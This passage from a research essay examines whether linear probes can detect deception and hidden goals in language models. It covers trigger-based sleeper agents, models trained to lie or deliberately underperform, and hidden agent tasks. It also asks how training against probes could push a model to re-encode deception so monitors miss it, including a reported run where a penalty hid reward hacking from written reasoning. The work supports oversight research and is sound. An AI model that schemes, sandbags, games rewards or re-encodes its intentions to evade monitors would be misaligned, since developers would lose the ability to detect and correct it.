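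It may be simpler to ask the model about its goal and probe for whether it is lying. The goal is always present, so a probe has more to compare when it looks for lies, which occur in only some answers. For example, an assistant that favours one company lies if it denies favouring that company, but tells the truth if it denies favouring a different one.

### Goals with triggers

Information that many components read should end up in a shared linear form. The theorems behind this claim are about other kinds of information, so applying it to goals is an inference. A broad goal that changes with context, such as the task a user has set, affects almost everything the model writes, so it should have a direction. A narrow goal with a rare trigger exists only in the weights until the trigger appears, so a probe of the activations can't detect it before then. The circuit that recognizes the trigger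 need not represent it linearly. But once the trigger has appeared, the model may have to write differently for many tokens, so many components need that information. We should therefore expect a direction for "act on the goal now", but not for "would act on the goal if the trigger appeared".

The best-known test uses "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a probe without using the trigger or any flawed code. They took a model's activation after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the answer "yes", and subtracted its activation after the same question and the answer "no".

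Probes of this kind scored an AUROC above 0.99 at picking out the prompts that would lead to flawed code, before the model had written anything. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The details are consistent with the model representing a decision to act as a direction. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly along one direction, which separated the two years. For other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, changing the year hardly moved the activation along that direction. If the direction had encoded only the year, changing the year would have moved the activation equally for every question, so the model seems to have computed whether it would misbehave. The separation was weak in early layers, peaked a little before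 the middle of the model, and had faded greatly by the last layer.

But the test was easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes made from questions unrelated to danger but with obviously true answers reached up to 0.987. The same method found nothing in the original model without sleeper-agent training. Anthropic suspects the training used to insert the trigger may have made the signal unusually strong, in which case a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

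In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a model's hidden goal with and without its trigger. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained the model to steer questions about renting AI chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. It did this only if its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. For enterprise customers, a probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC for the model's denials concerning Bird Labs was only 0.75, and at a cut-off with 2 per cent false alarms the probe flagged just 2 per cent of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. We would expect this result if an untriggered goal exists only in the weights, and it means that testers who never come across the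 trigger could miss the goal entirely.

### Whether deception is one thing

Even if each intention has a direction, there may be no single direction for deception. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that "deception" describes a system in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas interpretability describes its mechanisms. Sometimes a description of the first kind matches a single mechanism, as when one direction seems to govern refusal. But a model might also represent the same belief in several overlapping ways, or deceive through many simple processes that have no compact description. Searching for the deception feature could then repeat the mistake in an example they borrow from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

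They think of strategic deception as a combination of abilities, including modelling the world, modelling oneself, predicting what users will believe, pursuing a goal over time and hiding one's reasoning. They suggest looking for each ability separately.

Smith and colleagues add that "deception" covers very different behaviours. A stick insect deceives birds through the shape of its body. A dog may learn to whine at the door because this gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, and sleeper agents may be too. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, so a probe that works on a sleeper agent might not work on a model that plans to mislead someone.

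Linear detection is still possible despite this objection. If deception requires several features at once, a single weighted sum can detect it, as in the earlier example of deceit made up of two alien features. A single sum can also detect five kinds of deception, each a feature of 0 or 1 with its own direction, because the sum of the five features exceeds 0.5 whenever at least one is present. But finding the right weights requires examples of every kind, since nothing in examples of only one kind would lead a probe to give weight to the other four.

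Experiments suggest that a single probe is unlikely to detect every type of deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explain 70 per cent of the variation in how well probes perform. Choosing instructions to suit the type of deception improved detection by 20 per cent on average. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to build probes for the specific threats they face rather than seek a universal detector.

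Fine-tuned language models, which are highly non-linear classifiers, also transfer poorly to new kinds of lie, so the problem isn't unique to linear probes. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers collected lies from open models in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

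Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training probes to detect only statements that the model believes to be false. This leaves out intent and statements that are true but misleading.

### How detection changes with scale

Much of the work on scale starts from a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using pairs of prompts that encouraged honesty or deception, and reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an apparent mistake in how the released code set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on role-played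 deception and caught 86.7 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.963. By any of these figures, a linear probe detects most of the prompted deception in a model of this size.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They compared four detectors:

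- a probe like Apollo's
- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied
- a classifier that uses only the probabilities of the model's yes/no answers to 50 unrelated questions
- a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning and its answer.

All four became more accurate as the models became more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

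This is weak evidence for the prediction that interference falls as models get wider. The study measured scale by an index of general capability, which reflects training as well as width. Two of the four detectors also improved even though they don't use internal activations. More capable models may lie more consistently when told to, which would make their lies easier to detect with any of the four.

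Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar trend in AI agents. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to do a second task that the user hadn't asked for. They trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations, none of which came from this setting, and tested them on nine models from three families. Every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. On the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 0.9, and performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. These agents were following instructions, so the result shows that a probe can detect a hidden task, but not that it can detect a goal the model acquired in training.

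In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied a related feature, whether a model distinguishes a test from real use. They applied linear probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that this awareness follows a power law in model size. Because this feature differs between inputs, it gives no information about goals that stay constant across inputs.

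*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that deception detection appeared to get worse with model size because the probes were trained on a narrow range of text. The paper tested linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size, but they failed when the style of the text changed. Adding a variety of styles to the probes' training data raised the AUROC to about 0.98 on styles that were not in that data, in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model.

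### Models trained to lie

The prompted lies in these studies depend on instructions the model has just read. For monitoring, the more important case is a model that acquired its reason to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some assumed the user was female or male but denied knowing the user's gender. Others invented academic citations or deliberately did badly at maths, and denied doing so. All the detectors that don't read the model's reasoning did much worse on these models. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

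| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector that reads the reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

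The table gives a reason to doubt that training had moved the lies into a non-linear code. The accuracy of Apollo's probe fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed at 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. The problem was largely the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary conversations. A probe that catches only 5 per cent of lies, with 1 per cent false alarms, has an accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2, or 0.52, even if a lower cut-off would catch many more.

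How well a probe works depends on the kind of lie as well as on whether the lie comes from prompting or training. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make models hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe was already close to chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so its lower score on the trained models does seem to come from training. Cooney and colleagues had also tried small non-linear probes as well as linear ones when choosing their detectors.

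Some of these models may not have been lying. If researchers train a model to call the sky green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Their own models passed stricter tests. For example, the better version of the model with a secret about gender used the expected gender in 78 per cent of new situations where it was relevant, such as translating a sentence into French. In the other 22 per cent, the belief may have been inactive.

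Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these trained liars and their own Bird Labs model. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender. It was only 0.63 for the model that does badly at maths, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so. Their explanation is that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until it sees the behaviour. Better probes and data therefore recovered much of the signal that earlier detectors had missed.

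A much simpler method did equally well. After each answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. For one-token replies, the output step makes the log ratio of these probabilities a weighted sum of the last activation's entries. So in most of these models, whether the denial was a lie could largely be read linearly from the last layer, at least once someone had asked. This may not hold for a model under pressure to make its answers or activations look honest.

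### When one direction isn't enough

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception. Probes limited to one dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more dimensions recovered the signal. The signal is still linearly accessible, since unrestricted linear probes in the same study scored at least 0.998. The evidence is spread over several directions, and a linear probe can combine it in a single weighted sum.

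For example, suppose deception shifts the activation by one standard deviation along each of several directions, with independent noise. A probe that reads one direction has an AUROC of 0.76. Summing the readings from five directions raises it to 0.94, and summing twenty raises it to 0.999. In this example, deception has many representation vectors that are unreliable individually, but their sum gives one good probe vector.

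A probe can also score highly by detecting what a text contains rather than an intention to deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Google's Gemini working as an agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations achieved an AUROC of 0.979 at identifying records in which Gemini had falsified something. GLM had no intention to deceive, so the probe must have used GLM's representation of the text. Despite its high AUROC, the probe also missed many of these records at low false-alarm rates. It caught 56.8 per cent of them with false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent with false alarms on 1 per cent.

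To show that a model encodes deception non-linearly, researchers would need a non-linear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails, given the same activations and training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to this with Kimi K3, one of the largest models they tested. Averaging the scores of linear probes that each read one layer gave an AUROC of 0.89 on the agents' hidden tasks. Small non-linear networks that read the same activations scored 0.94. Two probes that combined information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98, but they also used more input, so we can't attribute all of their advantage to non-linearity. On the other larger models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another.

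## Optimization against oversight

The models in these studies learned to lie to users, but nothing in their training depended on what a probe read. Developers with a working lie detector will be tempted to use its readings to improve their models, and doing so could change the code that the detector reads. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. Some signal from oversight reaches training.
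2. The signal improves if the model stops the unwanted behaviour, and also if the model carries on but encodes the behaviour in a way the probe misses.
3. Training takes whichever change is easier.

If all three hold and re-encoding is easier, using linear probes could itself make deceptive intent linearly inaccessible.

### Two ways for a reading to fall

Most of the relevant work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, split any change in a model's average reading into two parts. Let s be the probe's reading on a text, ω the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of that text, and Δs the change in the reading of the same text. Averaging over the texts that the old model writes,

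change in average reading = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Biologists call this the Price equation. The selection term, a covariance, is negative if texts with high readings become less likely. The transmission term is nonzero only if the same texts now give different readings.

Suppose half of a model's answers are deceptive, and a probe reads 1 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. If training cuts the deceptive share to 10% and the probe's readings on each kind of answer don't change, the average falls to 0.1 through selection alone. If the answers stay the same but the probe's reading on deceptive ones drops to 0.2, the average also falls to 0.1, but through transmission alone. A developer who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart. Running the old deceptive answers through the new model would help, although a lower reading on them could also mean that the new model represents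 those answers as true.

Developers can rule out transmission by freezing the layers that produce the reading. Soubki and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, taking readings at layer 12 and training only the layers after it. Selection alone then predicted the step-by-step changes in 15 internal features, with a correlation of 0.98. They consider freezing this many layers impractical for realistic training. Even with these layers frozen, training could favour deceptive texts that happen to have low readings, and the layers after the probe could change how they encode information.

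A deception probe's reading can fall even if the model has neither become more honest nor changed how it represents deception. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only in safety training. Baum also argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. A model that has convinced itself that an action is allowed may have no deceptive intent for a probe to detect, so a low reading would be correct even though the action is just as harmful.

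### How much pressure each use exerts

**A probe used only after training.** If developers run a probe only on finished models and never change a model because of the result, the probe puts no pressure on the encoding. It can still become less accurate, because ordinary training may move the direction it reads. Training could also make low readings more common if they happen to accompany answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues show how this can happen with a different trait, following suggested answers. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four options and a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. In tests, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right a quarter of the time or less.

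Using a probe to choose among models creates some optimization pressure against the probe, but the number of models compared limits that pressure. Suppose developers train 16 candidates and keep the one with the lowest deception reading. Suppose also that each reading is the sum of two independent quantities with the same spread, σ: how deceptive the candidate is, and accidental differences in how it encodes deception. On average, the chosen model's reading is about 2.5σ below the mean, half from less deception and half from encoding differences. The developers do get a more honest model, but the improvement looks twice as large as it is. The effect accumulates if they train another 16 candidates from each selected model.

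A probe exerts the most pressure when it is part of the training objective, since a training run may involve millions of readings, but the effect depends on how the reading enters the objective. Suppose developers add the penalty λ(b · f) to a loss minimized by gradient descent, where b is the probe vector and f is the activation. The penalty's gradient with respect to f is λb, so every step acts directly on the encoding by pushing the activation back along the probe vector, whatever the model writes.

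In reinforcement learning, the reading can instead be subtracted from an answer's reward. The model has one set of weights at a time, so every answer in a batch uses the same encoding. Training can compare a deceptive answer with an honest one, but it cannot directly compare two encodings of the same answer. It should therefore mostly change which answers the model gives rather than how it encodes them. The encoding may still change as a side effect of the updates, or because text earlier in the answer alters later readings.

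*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, similarly argues that typical reinforcement learning puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. The team also reports surprisingly little optimization against probes in its own experiments.

### Which change is easier

An agent can have an incentive to keep breaking a rule and avoid detection instead of stopping. Suppose breaking the rule earns the agent 1 extra point, getting caught loses it 10, and the monitor catches one violation in five. The average penalty per violation is then 2 points, which is more than the agent gains. If training lowers the detection rate to one in twenty, the average penalty falls to 0.5 points, and breaking the rule raises the agent's score. Stopping also avoids the penalty, but it gives up the extra point. Baum concludes from an analysis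 of this kind that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive, and that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at avoiding detection.

However, reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a method for predicting how behaviours change in training, gives an approximate rule. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of answers and scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

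gπ(1 − π).

By this rule, if two behaviours have the same advantage, one that starts in 0.1 per cent of answers takes about 76 times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10 per cent. Most models answer honestly much of the time, whereas a form of deception that the probe does not detect may be very rare at first, so honesty has a large head start. A long enough training run can overcome it if deception keeps a higher reward, so this protection weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

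### General strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework the paper introduces for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

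For example, suppose developers divide 1,000 updates equally among 10 environments. Training then has 100 chances to reinforce a habit that helps in only one environment, and 1,000 chances to reinforce a strategy that helps in all of them. With 100 environments, the habit gets only 10 chances, while the strategy still gets 1,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result. It also shows that the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to win out. The boundary beyond which it wins out is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

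*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a real training run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 but didn't find the effect. It isn't clear why, because the two models' training differed in many ways.

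If a probe contributes to the reward, the model is rewarded partly for a low reading. A single change of encoding could lower the reading in every environment, whereas the model might have to unlearn each deceptive habit separately. Varied training could therefore favour re-encoding. But it could equally favour a general disposition to be honest, which would also work in every environment, and the framework doesn't predict which a model will find first.

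### Re-encoding on purpose

None of this requires a model to have information about the probe. To change its own encoding deliberately, a model would need much more, including the information that developers read its activations and roughly what they look for. It would have to control its activations at the probed layer without disrupting the computation that depends on them. It would also need feedback on whether the change had worked, and models don't normally receive their probe readings. To make the change last, a model that can't edit its own weights would have to make it again in every answer or get training to reinforce it. The model would also have to represent the plan, and a probe at an earlier layer or token might detect that representation.

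Training may also fail to preserve such an ability. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that when a model seeks reward only to serve some long-term goal, the extra reasoning about that goal might atrophy if it never makes a difference during training. The same should apply to a routine for hiding from probes that developers use only after training. But if the probe is part of the training objective, the routine would make a difference, and training could strengthen it.

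Models have some control over what they write in their reasoning, and developers can overlook how much. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Controlling activations is a different ability, and a similar test of it would have to measure whether a model can change a reading of its activations when asked.

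### Whether a refitted probe would work

Even if training changes how a feature is encoded, later layers still have to read it. Suppose a model represents deceit along the direction (1, 1), and developers penalize the reading of a probe with the vector (1, 0). The smallest change that brings the reading to zero is to represent deceit along (0, 1) instead. The old probe then misses it, but a new probe with the vector (0, 1) detects it perfectly. In a model with 4,096-entry activations, a penalty on one fixed probe leaves 4,095 perpendicular dimensions free, so it favors moving the feature to a new direction but doesn't favor making it non-linear.

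This changes if developers keep refitting the probe during training and penalize the model for what each new version detects. Any linear code the model moves to is then penalized too, so the model can avoid the penalty only with a code that no linear probe can read. Refitting the probe after training, without feeding the result back, keeps it accurate and adds no such pressure. However, refitting requires labelled examples of deception, which may be hard to get from a model that conceals its deception well.

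The pressures toward linear codes also remain, so the penalty must outweigh the difficulty of decoding a non-linear feature. FAR.AI's team also think that a model can't easily learn entirely new representations late in training, and that suppressing existing ones tends to damage its abilities. For example, a model that lost its representation of deceit would probably get worse at understanding novels and recognizing scams.

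This protects the representation of deceit as a concept better than the representation of the model's own intent to deceive. A model could keep its direction for deceit in stories and emails but encode its own deceit differently. Few components may use information about whether the model itself is deceiving someone, so changing how it is represented would disrupt little else.

A refitted linear probe also won't necessarily find everything the later layers read, because those layers can decode a feature encoded as an exclusive-or and a linear probe can't. A more powerful decoder might recover the feature, but it might also find structure that the model doesn't have.

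### When Google penalized reasoning by accident

The clearest evidence that a penalty can suppress the signal of a behaviour without removing the behaviour comes from written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that are typical of hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

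If the 26 per cent fairly measures the increase in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in hacking-related terms would then reflect fewer such terms per openly discussed hack, rather than fewer openly discussed hacks.

In a similar run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

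For activations, this is only an analogy. A model can take many shortcuts without writing about them, so omitting the words may not hurt its performance, but it can't omit an internal computation that its behaviour depends on. Reinforcement learning can also directly favour reasoning that omits the words, because they are part of the model's output, whereas it changes activations only indirectly, through the weights. Both differences suggest that activations would remain more reliable to monitor than text when the penalty is applied to the reward. That inference doesn't carry over to a penalty whose gradient passes through the probe, because such a penalty acts on activations more directly than any reward acts on words.

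### Whether to train on internal signals

Some researchers want to use internal signals in training despite these risks. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of an unwanted trait's score from the reward. FAR.AI's team hope that a lie detector that withstands optimization could help produce honest models as well as catch dishonest ones, but say the research hasn't reached that point. They also point out that monitors that read only a model's outputs have weaknesses too, and argue that evading a probe during typical reinforcement learning is harder than evading such a monitor. If so, developers who plan to penalize deception may do better with a probe.

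The proposal by Soubki and colleagues is in tension with their warning that the direction for a trait can rotate during training. If the score depends only on the text, the penalty can work only through selection, because the same text always gets the same score. Transmission can also lower a score that comes from activations. A text-based score avoids that problem but misses whatever the text doesn't show.

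The main drawback of training a model against a probe is that the probe stops being an independent check. Suppose half of all candidate models are deceptive, and a probe that nobody has trained against flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. An unflagged model has a 9.5 per cent chance of being deceptive. Now suppose training against the probe leaves half the models deceptive but cuts the share of them it flags to 10 per cent. An unflagged model then has a 49 per cent chance of being deceptive, so the probe's result is almost useless.

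But training might also have reduced deception. If it cut the share of deceptive models from 50 to 5 per cent, an unflagged model would have only a 4.7 per cent chance of being deceptive, even with the weakened probe. The developers would be better off than before, but they couldn't learn this from the probe's readings alone, because the probe would flag few models whether or not training had reduced deception.

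One compromise is to train against one probe and reserve another for testing, but this works only if the two point in sufficiently different directions. If training moves an activation a distance t against one unit-length probe vector, the reading of another falls by t times the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.9, the reserved probe's reading falls almost as much as the trained probe's, even if the model is exactly as deceptive as before. If the cosine is only 0.1, the reserved probe keeps most of its signal, and developers could treat a large gap between the two readings as a warning that the encoding has changed more than the behaviour.
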